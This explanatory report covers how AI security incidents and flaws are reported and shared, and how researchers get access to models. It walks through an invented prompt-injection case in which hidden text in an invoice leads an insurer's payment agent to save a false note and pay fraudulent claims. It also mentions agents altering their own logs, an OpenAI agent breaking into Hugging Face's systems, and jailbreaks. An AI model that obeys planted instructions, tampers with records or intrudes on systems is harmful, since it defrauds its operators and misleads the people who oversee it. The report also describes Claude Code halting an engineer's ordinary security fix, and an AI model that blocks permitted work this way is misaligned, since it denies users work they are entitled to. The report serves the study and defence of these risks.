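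One input and one output may be enough to describe a classifier's mistake, but incidents involving agents need much longer records. An agent might read a document on Monday, save a note to its memory and act on the note on Friday, after consulting two other agents. Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts from universities and companies to work out what a report on an attack on an agent should contain. They want the report to include the agent's messages, its reasoning and every change to its memory. They also want it to state which tools the agent could use and which it used, how much freedom its designers intended it to have and how much it had at the time, and on whose behalf it was acting.

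Few firms keep all of this. EU law requires firms to keep logs for at least six months, but an attacker could alter an agent's memory in small steps over a longer period. Pustozerova and colleagues concede that storing so much data is expensive and may conflict with privacy law, and they do not specify which items a report must include.

### An invented incident

Suppose a Belgian car insurer uses an agent that reads repair invoices and can pay up to €500 without human approval. Someone sends an invoice with invisible text telling the agent to remember a garage as "pre-approved", and the agent saves the note. Over the next three weeks, it pays 62 false invoices from that garage, totalling €27,280, before a clerk notices. The insurer wants to warn others without letting customers or other fraudsters identify the company.

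| Internal record | Anonymised report | What researchers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Name and country of the insurer | "Financial services, Europe" | The chance to ask questions, or to notice two reports of one attack |
| Name and version of the model | "Commercial language model" | A test of whether newer versions resist the attack |
| The hidden text and its place in the invoice | "Hidden instruction in a document" | The means to repeat the attack, or to judge whether someone computed the wording or guessed it |
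| Messages, memory and payments in order | "Memory altered, payments made" | The step at which a defence could have stopped the attack |
| €500 limit without human approval | "Agent could make payments" | A realistic account of what the attacker could do |
| 62 payments in three weeks, €27,280 | "Loss of €10,000 to €100,000" | How quickly the firm noticed |

Another company could still use the anonymised report to check whether a document can change its agent's memory, and researchers could include the incident in their counts. But a researcher who wanted to build a defence would have to make up the hidden text, and practitioners already complain that researchers defend against made-up attacks. The insurer would probably not have to report the fraud under any of the laws above, since it doesn't develop frontier models and nobody was hurt.

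More detailed categories would help researchers but could identify the firm. Suppose a database holds 200 reports and describes each by five characteristics with four options each. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations, so most reports would be the only one with their combination, and someone who knows the industry might guess the firm. With three characteristics and three options each, there are only 27 combinations, or an average of about seven reports per combination. This protects firms better, but a specific label such as "prompt injection" may have to be replaced with a broader one such as "malicious input". Pustozerova and colleagues recommend coarse categories and no free text in standard reports. They would allow more detail when someone needs to reproduce an attack or a court needs evidence.

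Anonymity works much better for insurers than for frontier labs. Europe has many insurers, but only a few companies build the most capable models. If there are five, a reader who guesses at random has a 20% chance of being right, and a mention of the agent's task or the date may be enough to identify the company.

To keep some of the technical value, Bieringer and colleagues propose that an independent body receive the full report, identify the cause and reproduce the attack on a public model with different data. In the insurer's case, the body could write its own invoice with hidden text, show that a public model saves the false note, and publish the invoice. It would also confirm that the demonstration matches a real incident, without naming the insurer.

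This works only if the body finds the right cause. If the agent paid the invoices because of a faulty permission setting and the note made no difference, the demonstration would lead researchers to study the wrong problem. The demonstration also wouldn't reveal how the original attacker wrote the text.

### When reports leak secrets

A report can give away more than the firm intended. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that if a company has to report incidents, someone might attack it just to make it reveal how its system works. The logs needed to reconstruct an attack may contain customers' data, trade secrets or passwords, so the firm has to decide what to remove before it sends anything.

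Publishing only totals can still expose a firm. Suppose a database publishes the number of reports in a category once there are at least five. A company that files four false reports and then sees the category appear knows that someone else has reported such an attack. If only one of its competitors uses that kind of agent, the company also knows who filed the report.

AI can make the leak worse if firms use it to write the reports. The insurer's logs include the attacker's hidden text. An agent that reads those logs to draft the report could follow a second instruction in the same invoice, such as one to copy customers' names into the draft. A compromised agent might also alter its own logs, and the report would then be based on false records. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want logs that nobody can change without detection.

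They present these as risks to study and describe no actual cases. They also cite aviation as evidence that rules can both require reports and protect the people who make them. EU rules require certain aviation safety events to be reported and identifying details to be removed, and they shield people who report honest mistakes from punishment. The comparison is limited because an attacker might use incident reports to plan the next attack, which isn't a concern with hazards such as bad weather.

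### How experts rank incident sharing

The 2026 agenda *AI Security Priorities* ranks "information and incident sharing" second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among the priorities for the field. The ranking began with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts added ideas and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort, and researchers counted the existing efforts in each area. The formula was:

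cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Gekker and colleagues then merged three projects into one priority, which had a better pair of ranks than any of the three projects alone.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Governments share intelligence about threats with the labs | 46.75 (2nd) | 0.14 |
| A body for sharing across industry and government, such as an AI-ISAC | 37.89 (7th) | 0.08 |
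| Recommendations on how to report AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 (7th) |

A project in which governments warn labs about spies and hackers ranks second in importance, and it doesn't require the labs to reveal anything. The reporting recommendations moved from seventh to sixth in cost-effectiveness because the final list left out a project already listed under importance. An AI-ISAC did much worse on cost-effectiveness than written recommendations.

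Small changes in opinion could also have reordered the list. Before averaging, Gekker and colleagues converted the 1-to-5 ratings into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. The AI-ISAC's average of 37.89 is possible only if nine people rated it and four of them gave it a 4. If one of those four had given it a 5, its average would have risen to 47.89 and it would have ranked first.

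Irregular's conflict of interest matters less here than elsewhere in the agenda. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, and two of the agenda's authors founded the company and own shares in it. Their disclosure lists testing, auditing, standards and public-private partnerships, but not incident sharing, as recommendations that could bring Irregular business.

The choice of participants matters more. The workshop had seven people from industry, four from government and three from civil society, with no separate category for universities. The agenda describes sharing "across AI labs, industry, and government". It does suggest collecting real incidents for research, but as one of several smaller projects to pursue if no central body exists.

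### Researchers outside the group

Academics would not learn much from better information sharing among firms alone. Irregular privately warned the labs about its faulty tests in July 2026, but the public, including university researchers, learned nothing about Google's case for another seven weeks.

Working with people from industry doesn't guarantee access to their cases either. The contributors to *Beyond Predictable Paths* include staff of Microsoft, IBM and Qualcomm, but its chart of incidents involving agents relies on the OECD's collection, which draws on the media, and on another published source. The company experts gave useful advice on what a report should contain, but the paper includes no confidential incidents.

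Sharing among firms could even widen the gap between firms and academics. Suppose 20 firms each see two attacks a year that no other firm sees, and one attack in ten becomes public. Without sharing, a firm knows about its own two and roughly four others, while a researcher knows about four. If the firms pool everything, each knows about 40 and the researcher still knows about four. The firms would then have more reason to think academics are out of touch.

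Academics could benefit indirectly. Firms that share information with each other may find out which problems they can't solve, and ask a university for help. Suppliers may build better defences, which researchers can then test. Both benefits depend on someone deciding to pass the information on, which none of the company-run arrangements requires.

US law doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The 2015 act covers sharing between "nonfederal entities", which appear to include universities, although it protects only certain kinds of technical information and may lapse within days. A sharing body could also publish yearly totals without naming anyone, as long as it included how many members it has and how many AI systems they run. California's first summary, due in 2027, will test how useful such totals are. If only two or three labs report an incident, the state may have to leave out nearly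 everything that would interest a researcher.

The independent body that Bieringer and colleagues propose would help academics more than a members-only group. It could let researchers study the confidential reports under restrictions, and put them in touch with firms that had reported anonymously. METR already does something similar on a very small scale with its two anonymous cases. Bieringer and colleagues would rather not have a national government run the body, because US funding for the CVE list nearly ran out in April 2025. They also reject insurance companies, which have their own interest in the data. But the body would need funding, and if the labs paid for it, researchers might suspect it of withholding some reports from them.

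## Ways to give researchers access, and what it costs in independence

Academics who can't join a members-only group may still see real systems if a firm gives them access. Firms usually set conditions, so a researcher may get better evidence but lose some freedom to publish it. The table shows typical terms, though agreements differ.

| Arrangement | What researchers see | Who controls publication | Who pays | What the firm gains |
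|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint papers and visiting posts | Internal systems and data | The firm, which usually reviews drafts | The firm, sometimes with a university | Expertise, and influence over the topic |
| Field data under agreement | Records the firm selects | Researchers, within the contract's limits | Mostly research grants | Free analysis |
| Competitions | A test version of a system | Organisers and contestants | Sponsors | Many attacks for a fixed price |
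| Bug bounties | Usually what a customer sees | Often the firm | The firm, if a report succeeds | Flaws it can fix before others hear of them |
| Researcher access programmes | A model, on better terms than customers get | Depends on the programme | The firm, which gives free or cheap access | Tests by people it has chosen |
| Public-private laboratories | Systems or data that partners offer | The partners | Taxpayers and partners | Research, and perhaps products |
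| Government institutes | Models, often before release | The institute, within its agreement with the firm | Taxpayers | Specialist testing |

### Working with a firm

Joint papers have supplied some of the best evidence about real attacks. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* had authors from Meta and Norton as well as from universities, and Google researchers carried out the attack on Gmail. A firm's employees can explain how its whole system fits together, which outsiders can rarely work out from the system's answers. But readers of a joint paper seldom know what the firm asked to have left out.

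A professor can learn just as much from a visiting post. Most leading AI organisations offer one in some form, according to Purdue University computer scientist Saurabh Bagchi in *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?* (BLOG@CACM, 2025).

A firm can also share records without hiring the researchers, as the security company did when it let Apruzzese and colleagues see a month of suspicious web pages. Readers lose little if the contract lets the firm remove customers' names from a draft, but letting it veto the whole paper can mislead them about an entire field. Suppose ten universities each study a different firm's system, and five find a serious weakness. If the firms block three of those five papers, seven papers appear and only two report a serious weakness. Readers would think 29% of the systems studied had a serious weakness, when the actual figure was 50%.

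A competition doesn't require access to a live system, but the test version may be unrealistic. In the 2021 phishing contest, contestants got more information about each page from the detectors than a phisher would normally get from a filter. Contestants can also keep secrets, as the second-placed team did.

### Bounties and access by application

Bug bounties pay outsiders for the flaws they report. OpenAI runs several. Someone who reaches data or features beyond their permissions should report it to the Security Bug Bounty. OpenAI says its newer Safety Bug Bounty accepts issues with "meaningful abuse and safety risks" that don't count as security vulnerabilities, such as answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the safety programme excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) that produce only rude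 language or easily searchable information.

The strictest terms apply to biology. OpenAI opened applications for its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* in April 2026. The company invites people from a vetted list and reviews other applicants. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that makes the model answer all five biology safety questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI later doubled the reward and added GPT-5.6. Participants must keep their prompts, the model's answers and all their findings confidential.

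Secrecy is easy to justify here, because a working prompt might help someone make a biological weapon. But the terms suit a professional tester better than an academic, because a doctoral student who wins can't put the method in a thesis. The expected payment is also small. If 50 equally skilled people enter and there is an even chance that one of them succeeds, each would earn $500 on average (0.5 × $50,000 ÷ 50), ignoring the smaller awards OpenAI may give for partial success.

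Researcher access programmes offer selected people subsidised use of a model, or more access to it than customers get. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an applicant get in. Applicants without connections might never hear back. Longpre and his co-authors suspect that a backlog and too few staff were part of the reason.

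Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They concede that this leaves out people who never attempted such research or were too worried about the legal risk to start.

### Safe harbour

Most researchers who test a commercial AI model have no special arrangement with its developer. They open an account like any customer, and the terms of service may forbid what they want to do. In 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. Longpre and his co-authors knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether the generator copied existing works.

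A researcher can lose more from an account suspension than they would have gained from the study that caused it. For example, a team might run five projects through one account and consider adding a sixth of equal value that has a 25% chance of getting the account closed. The team could expect to lose 1.25 projects in order to gain one, so it is sensible for them to avoid the sixth project, even if the public would benefit from the results.

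Fear of suspension may also help explain why researchers and practitioners worry about different attacks. According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers might choose milder attacks over dangerous ones, or test text when images would be more revealing. Much of the research they knew of concerned Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could download and test without an account, and the models of OpenAI, which often enforced its rules laxly. In such cases the choice of target depends partly on what a company allows, and may be a poor guide to where the risk is greatest.

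Longpre and his co-authors propose that firms offer researchers two kinds of safe harbour. In the legal kind, a firm promises not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows its rules for disclosing flaws. In the United States a firm might otherwise sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which deals with unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law against breaking technical locks. There is some evidence that the risk is real. When The New York Times sued OpenAI, the company sought to have the case dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper had hacked its model.

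The technical kind protects researchers' accounts. A firm could let trusted universities or non-profits decide who counts as a researcher, or give suspended researchers a fair way to appeal. Without it, a researcher who is safe from a lawsuit could still lose access to the model halfway through a study.

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. The proposal would judge people by their conduct, so anyone who harms users or breaks the disclosure rules would lose protection. That works for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for blocking accounts, because a firm has to decide whether to block a suspicious user before it knows what the user intends. University review would help, but it would exclude skilled people who don't belong to a university.

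Some firms had safe harbours in 2024, mostly for traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to an account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which gave little assurance to researchers whose findings might embarrass them. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, though the scope remained unclear.

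The split between safety and security, which already confuses terminology, also affects researchers' legal position. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged bounties and legal protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research. A professor who broke into a chatbot's user database might therefore have had better legal protection than one who got the chatbot to write hate speech.

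Public promises have since become somewhat broader. In 2022 the US Justice Department had said it would no longer bring criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, though a firm could still sue a researcher or close their account. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, published a standard promise that firms can make to people who test their AI. According to CyberScoop, it is meant to cover AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as security. The promise helps a researcher only if the firm that owns the system adopts it, and HackerOne benefits if more firms invite testers.

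Neither kind of promise from a firm can make illegal material legal. A researcher who tests whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children may commit a crime if it does. In some places, even sending the evidence to the developer may be illegal. Longpre and his co-authors therefore want governments to provide clear guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection for such tests.

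### Reporting a flaw to several firms

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw to the responsible firm and waits to publish until the firm has had time to fix it. This is harder with AI because one flaw may affect many firms. Suppose a student finds a sentence that gets past the safety rules of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, reports it to all three, and proposes to publish after 90 days. If one firm fixes the problem in a week and another needs six months, publishing after 90 days exposes the slower firm's users, but waiting longer leaves everyone else uninformed.

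Researchers can find it difficult even to work out where to report a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, and drew on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many of the AI researchers consulted didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Some developers had two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Many people simply posted their jailbreaks on social media.

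Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. The forms also varied widely in length, from seven fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on MITRE's. A researcher who reported the same flaw to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the US flaw-reporting centre CERT would have to fill in at least 30 fields across four forms.

Developers didn't get the details they needed. To reproduce a problem with Claude, for example, an engineer wants to know the version, whether the user had switched on extended reasoning, and whether they reached the model through its website or another company's product. Most forms asked only for the model's name. A researcher may think a report is complete and never hear that the engineer couldn't make the attack work.

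Firms also tend to keep the reports they receive to themselves. In the study, eight of the 12 systems, including three run by developers, coordinate with other organisations. Yet the researchers found little evidence that developers publish reports or share them with competitors, even when a competitor's model could have the same flaw. They describe AI flaw reporting as "decades behind" the software industry's.

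A free form with six required fields lets people send one report to any number of developers, agencies and databases. It follows a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others, and accepts every kind of flaw and incident except cases involving child sexual abuse material, for which it directs people to the proper authorities. An earlier paper, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), suggested that recipients subscribe to topics, so that Meta, for example, would automatically receive reports tagged with the name of its Llama model.

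The form's designers have an interest in its success, and they haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. An easier form may also bring firms more worthless reports, which their staff still have to read. A central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so the form keeps no copies of reports by default. CERT, MITRE and several developers helped to design it, and some have promised to connect it to their own systems. Academics have often released tools without such commitments from the firms meant to use them.

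### Restricted models and open ones

Security researchers also need capable models as tools, but the models' safeguards can hinder their work. A person who asks how a piece of malware survives a restart may want to remove it or to copy it, and the question looks the same either way.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the data from the attack with leading US models, which refused. They turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters report. Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue said defenders everywhere needed more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones". OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

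The report describes one company using one Chinese model for an urgent task, along with fears that others will follow, but the story became an example of security researchers abandoning American models. Hugging Face's business is built around sharing open models, so Delangue also has a commercial reason to recommend them.

Bianco (2026), writing for the network company Cisco, made the same complaint in *The safety penalty*, arguing that increasingly restrictive models hamper teams responding to an attack. Cisco sells security services, though its staff do deal with such attacks. A software engineer describes a more ordinary case in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). Claude Code found a security problem in the engineer's own product that took one line to fix, and then its safeguards stopped the work.

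Anthropic lets people apply for an exemption. The engineer objected that applicants had to wait several business days, hand over identity documents and give up any special limits on how long Anthropic keeps their data, and might still be refused. The identity and data requirements could be serious problems for a university. A researcher may, for example, have promised a hospital or a firm not to let anyone else store its data.

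Anthropic has a reasonable defence. It first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that a comparable open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, has since arrived. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. At the lower rate, an attacker making three independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards.

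Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but its figures also support the critics' case. Refusing to help a verified defender protects fewer people if criminals can easily use an open model, as Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters in July. The strongest argument against dropping safeguards altogether is that attackers have already tricked restricted models by pretending to do defensive work. Faster, less intrusive checks on applicants would address more of both sides' concerns than either open access or refusal.

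Open models also let academics repeat one another's experiments years later, because a developer can't easily withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The developer of a commercial service may change or retire its model before a paper appears. But results from an open model don't automatically apply to a commercial one with different training, filters and monitoring.

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

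The British government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024, with over £8 million, to bring the two sides together more permanently. Its partners are government departments and agencies, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute and Plexal, a London innovation company.

Plexal's *LASR work commences* describes each partner's job. Five Oxford departments planned to support ten doctoral students, and a separate Oxford centre would study risks in the supply of AI components. The Turing Institute took on research into detecting interference with models. Queen's was already studying how to protect AI that detects malware, and how to prove mathematically that the AI in self-driving vehicles behaves correctly. Plexal brings in companies and helps turn research into products.

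Cisco has since joined a collaboration with the intelligence agency GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre and LASR, according to LASR's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security*. The collaboration is meant to fund or host research and demonstration projects in the north-west of England.

According to LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*, a company that wants to work with LASR describes a system, dataset or scenario, and the two sides agree on objectives and safeguards. LASR's academics have no general right to inspect companies' systems, so their access depends on firms volunteering problems, and a firm that has hidden an embarrassing attack has little reason to volunteer it.

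By 2026 LASR had more activity than results. In March its *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* named three areas of work (AI supply chains, agents and infrastructure) but listed no papers or findings. According to LASR's *Advancing knowledge. Driving growth. Securing the future of AI*, a call for work on supply chains ran from March to July, and there were no openings for doctoral students. By July LASR had closed LASR Connect, an online community where members could share knowledge.

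This doesn't mean the laboratory has failed. A British doctorate usually takes three or four years, so the first ten students would barely have finished. Universities also publish papers under their own names, and a programme that involves GCHQ may produce work it can't publish. But LASR's website has no example of a company showing researchers an attack they would otherwise have missed, which would be the best test of whether the laboratory narrows the gap.

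The £8 million, or roughly $10 million, is modest by the standards of the labs being studied. Bagchi put the salary of a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind at around $250,000, so the money would pay about 40 such people for one year, with nothing left for computers. It would go further in a university, since Bagchi put a doctoral student's pay in the United States at $25,000 to $35,000.

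The government wants LASR to improve national security and lead to new British products, and these two purposes may also conflict. A start-up that hopes to sell a defence has reason to keep how it works private, and the security services may have their own reasons for secrecy. The public pays for much of the research, but neither purpose requires the partners to share what they learn with other academics.

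### Government testers and hired auditors

Government institutes can get more access to the most capable models than most universities can. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading labs have let it test models before release. The labs grant this access voluntarily, which became a problem in September 2026.

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which drew on Politico's original story. A senior US official said the aim was to ensure American systems were secure first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. On 22 September the two companies released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.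 Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called losing access to these models the institute's second blow that month.

The request was only for a delay. On 1 December the institute published results for two other OpenAI models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It had tested them with their safeguards off, which normally requires the developer's cooperation. But a delay still matters if the institute gets a model only after the public does, because it is then too late for the developer to fix a problem before release.

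Voluntary access might also make an institute reluctant to criticise the firms that grant it. Britain's institute has shown little sign of this so far. In October, after Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1, the institute published a detailed analysis of how an earlier Claude model had attacked a real software project. The September episode suggests that a government can cut off access as easily as a company can, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the testing.

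A lab's own government can also restrict access to its models because of what outsiders find. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly in response to a call from Amazon's chief executive, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable write proofs of concept, short programs that demonstrate a flaw and that security teams often use to understand what to fix. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the decision.

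Anthropic brought in a well-known outside specialist to assess Amazon's concerns. The specialist had helped the Defense Department create its own bug bounty, but the administration responded by calling them a "radical Democrat". An expert the company chooses is easy to dismiss as partisan. If a report about one jailbreak leads to restrictions on a lab's newest models, the lab may also become less willing to invite such reports.

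Auditors could provide more regular scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement implements voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start before they know exactly what to check.

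An auditor can see records that a firm would never give to a university, but the firm is the auditor's customer. Longpre and colleagues warned in 2024 of conflicts of interest when companies choose their own evaluators. Financial auditors are also tempted to keep clients happy. An audit would be more useful to academics if the auditor published how many attacks the firm had detected and how the firm looked for them, but a firm can meet its commitment to hire an auditor without promising either.

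### Whether closeness silences researchers

Bagchi's essay makes the most direct argument that security researchers should keep some distance from firms. He grants that industry has the computing power, data and money. Training a leading model costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so no university team would attempt it. For AI research in general, he thinks the best arrangement is obviously a university job combined with a visiting post at a company, but he doesn't think this works for security.

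His reason is that companies often forbid their employees, explicitly or implicitly, to expose weaknesses in company products, whereas academics build their reputations by finding them. Bagchi argues on BLOG@CACM that academics can do much of this work without a company's computers, because firms such as Meta, Google and Mistral have released trained models that a university can inspect and adapt cheaply. He also thinks the pay gap is exaggerated, because universities have raised AI salaries and many professors work part-time for companies.

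The essay relies on examples more than on measurements. Bagchi mentions Geoffrey Hinton, who stepped back from Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Nicholas Carlini, who left Google DeepMind in March 2025. Hinton wanted to talk about the risks of AI in general, not to publish a flaw in a Google product. Bagchi gives no reason for Carlini's departure. Carlini went to Anthropic, another frontier lab, so his move is at best evidence that some companies suit a security researcher better than others, not that he needed a university.

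Companies sometimes let employees criticise their products in public, which counts against a simple version of the argument that employees lack independence. Carlini helped carry out the attack on Gmail while working at Google, and Google let the team publish it. The Microsoft team that found many weaknesses in deployed systems also worked for the company that ran them. However, such papers can't reveal what companies suppressed.

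Academics are also less free than Bagchi suggests. A lab doesn't employ them, but it can still influence what they study, because they may depend on an account it can close, on free credits, or on an invitation to the next access programme. Longpre and his co-authors compare this with social media, where platforms used their terms of service to limit research that might embarrass them.

Practitioners have a different objection to distance. They say outsiders end up studying the wrong systems. A university can download an open model, calculate its gradients and test whether it follows a hidden instruction. But it can't learn from that model how often fraudsters try this attack on a bank, or whether the bank's payment limits would stop them.

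Which arrangement is better therefore depends partly on the research question. A researcher testing whether an attack is possible may need only the model and permission to publish. Measuring how common the attack is requires a firm's records, and researchers then have more reason to worry about who selected them. For instance, a bank might provide records of every suspected attack from a given year and let an independent person check that none are missing.

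The agreement could also set the terms for publication before anyone knows the results. The bank might get 60 days to fix a flaw and the right to remove customers' details, but no say over the conclusions. It would have to accept the risk of an unwelcome paper before the study starts. If it refuses, the researchers at least find out before spending a year on the work.
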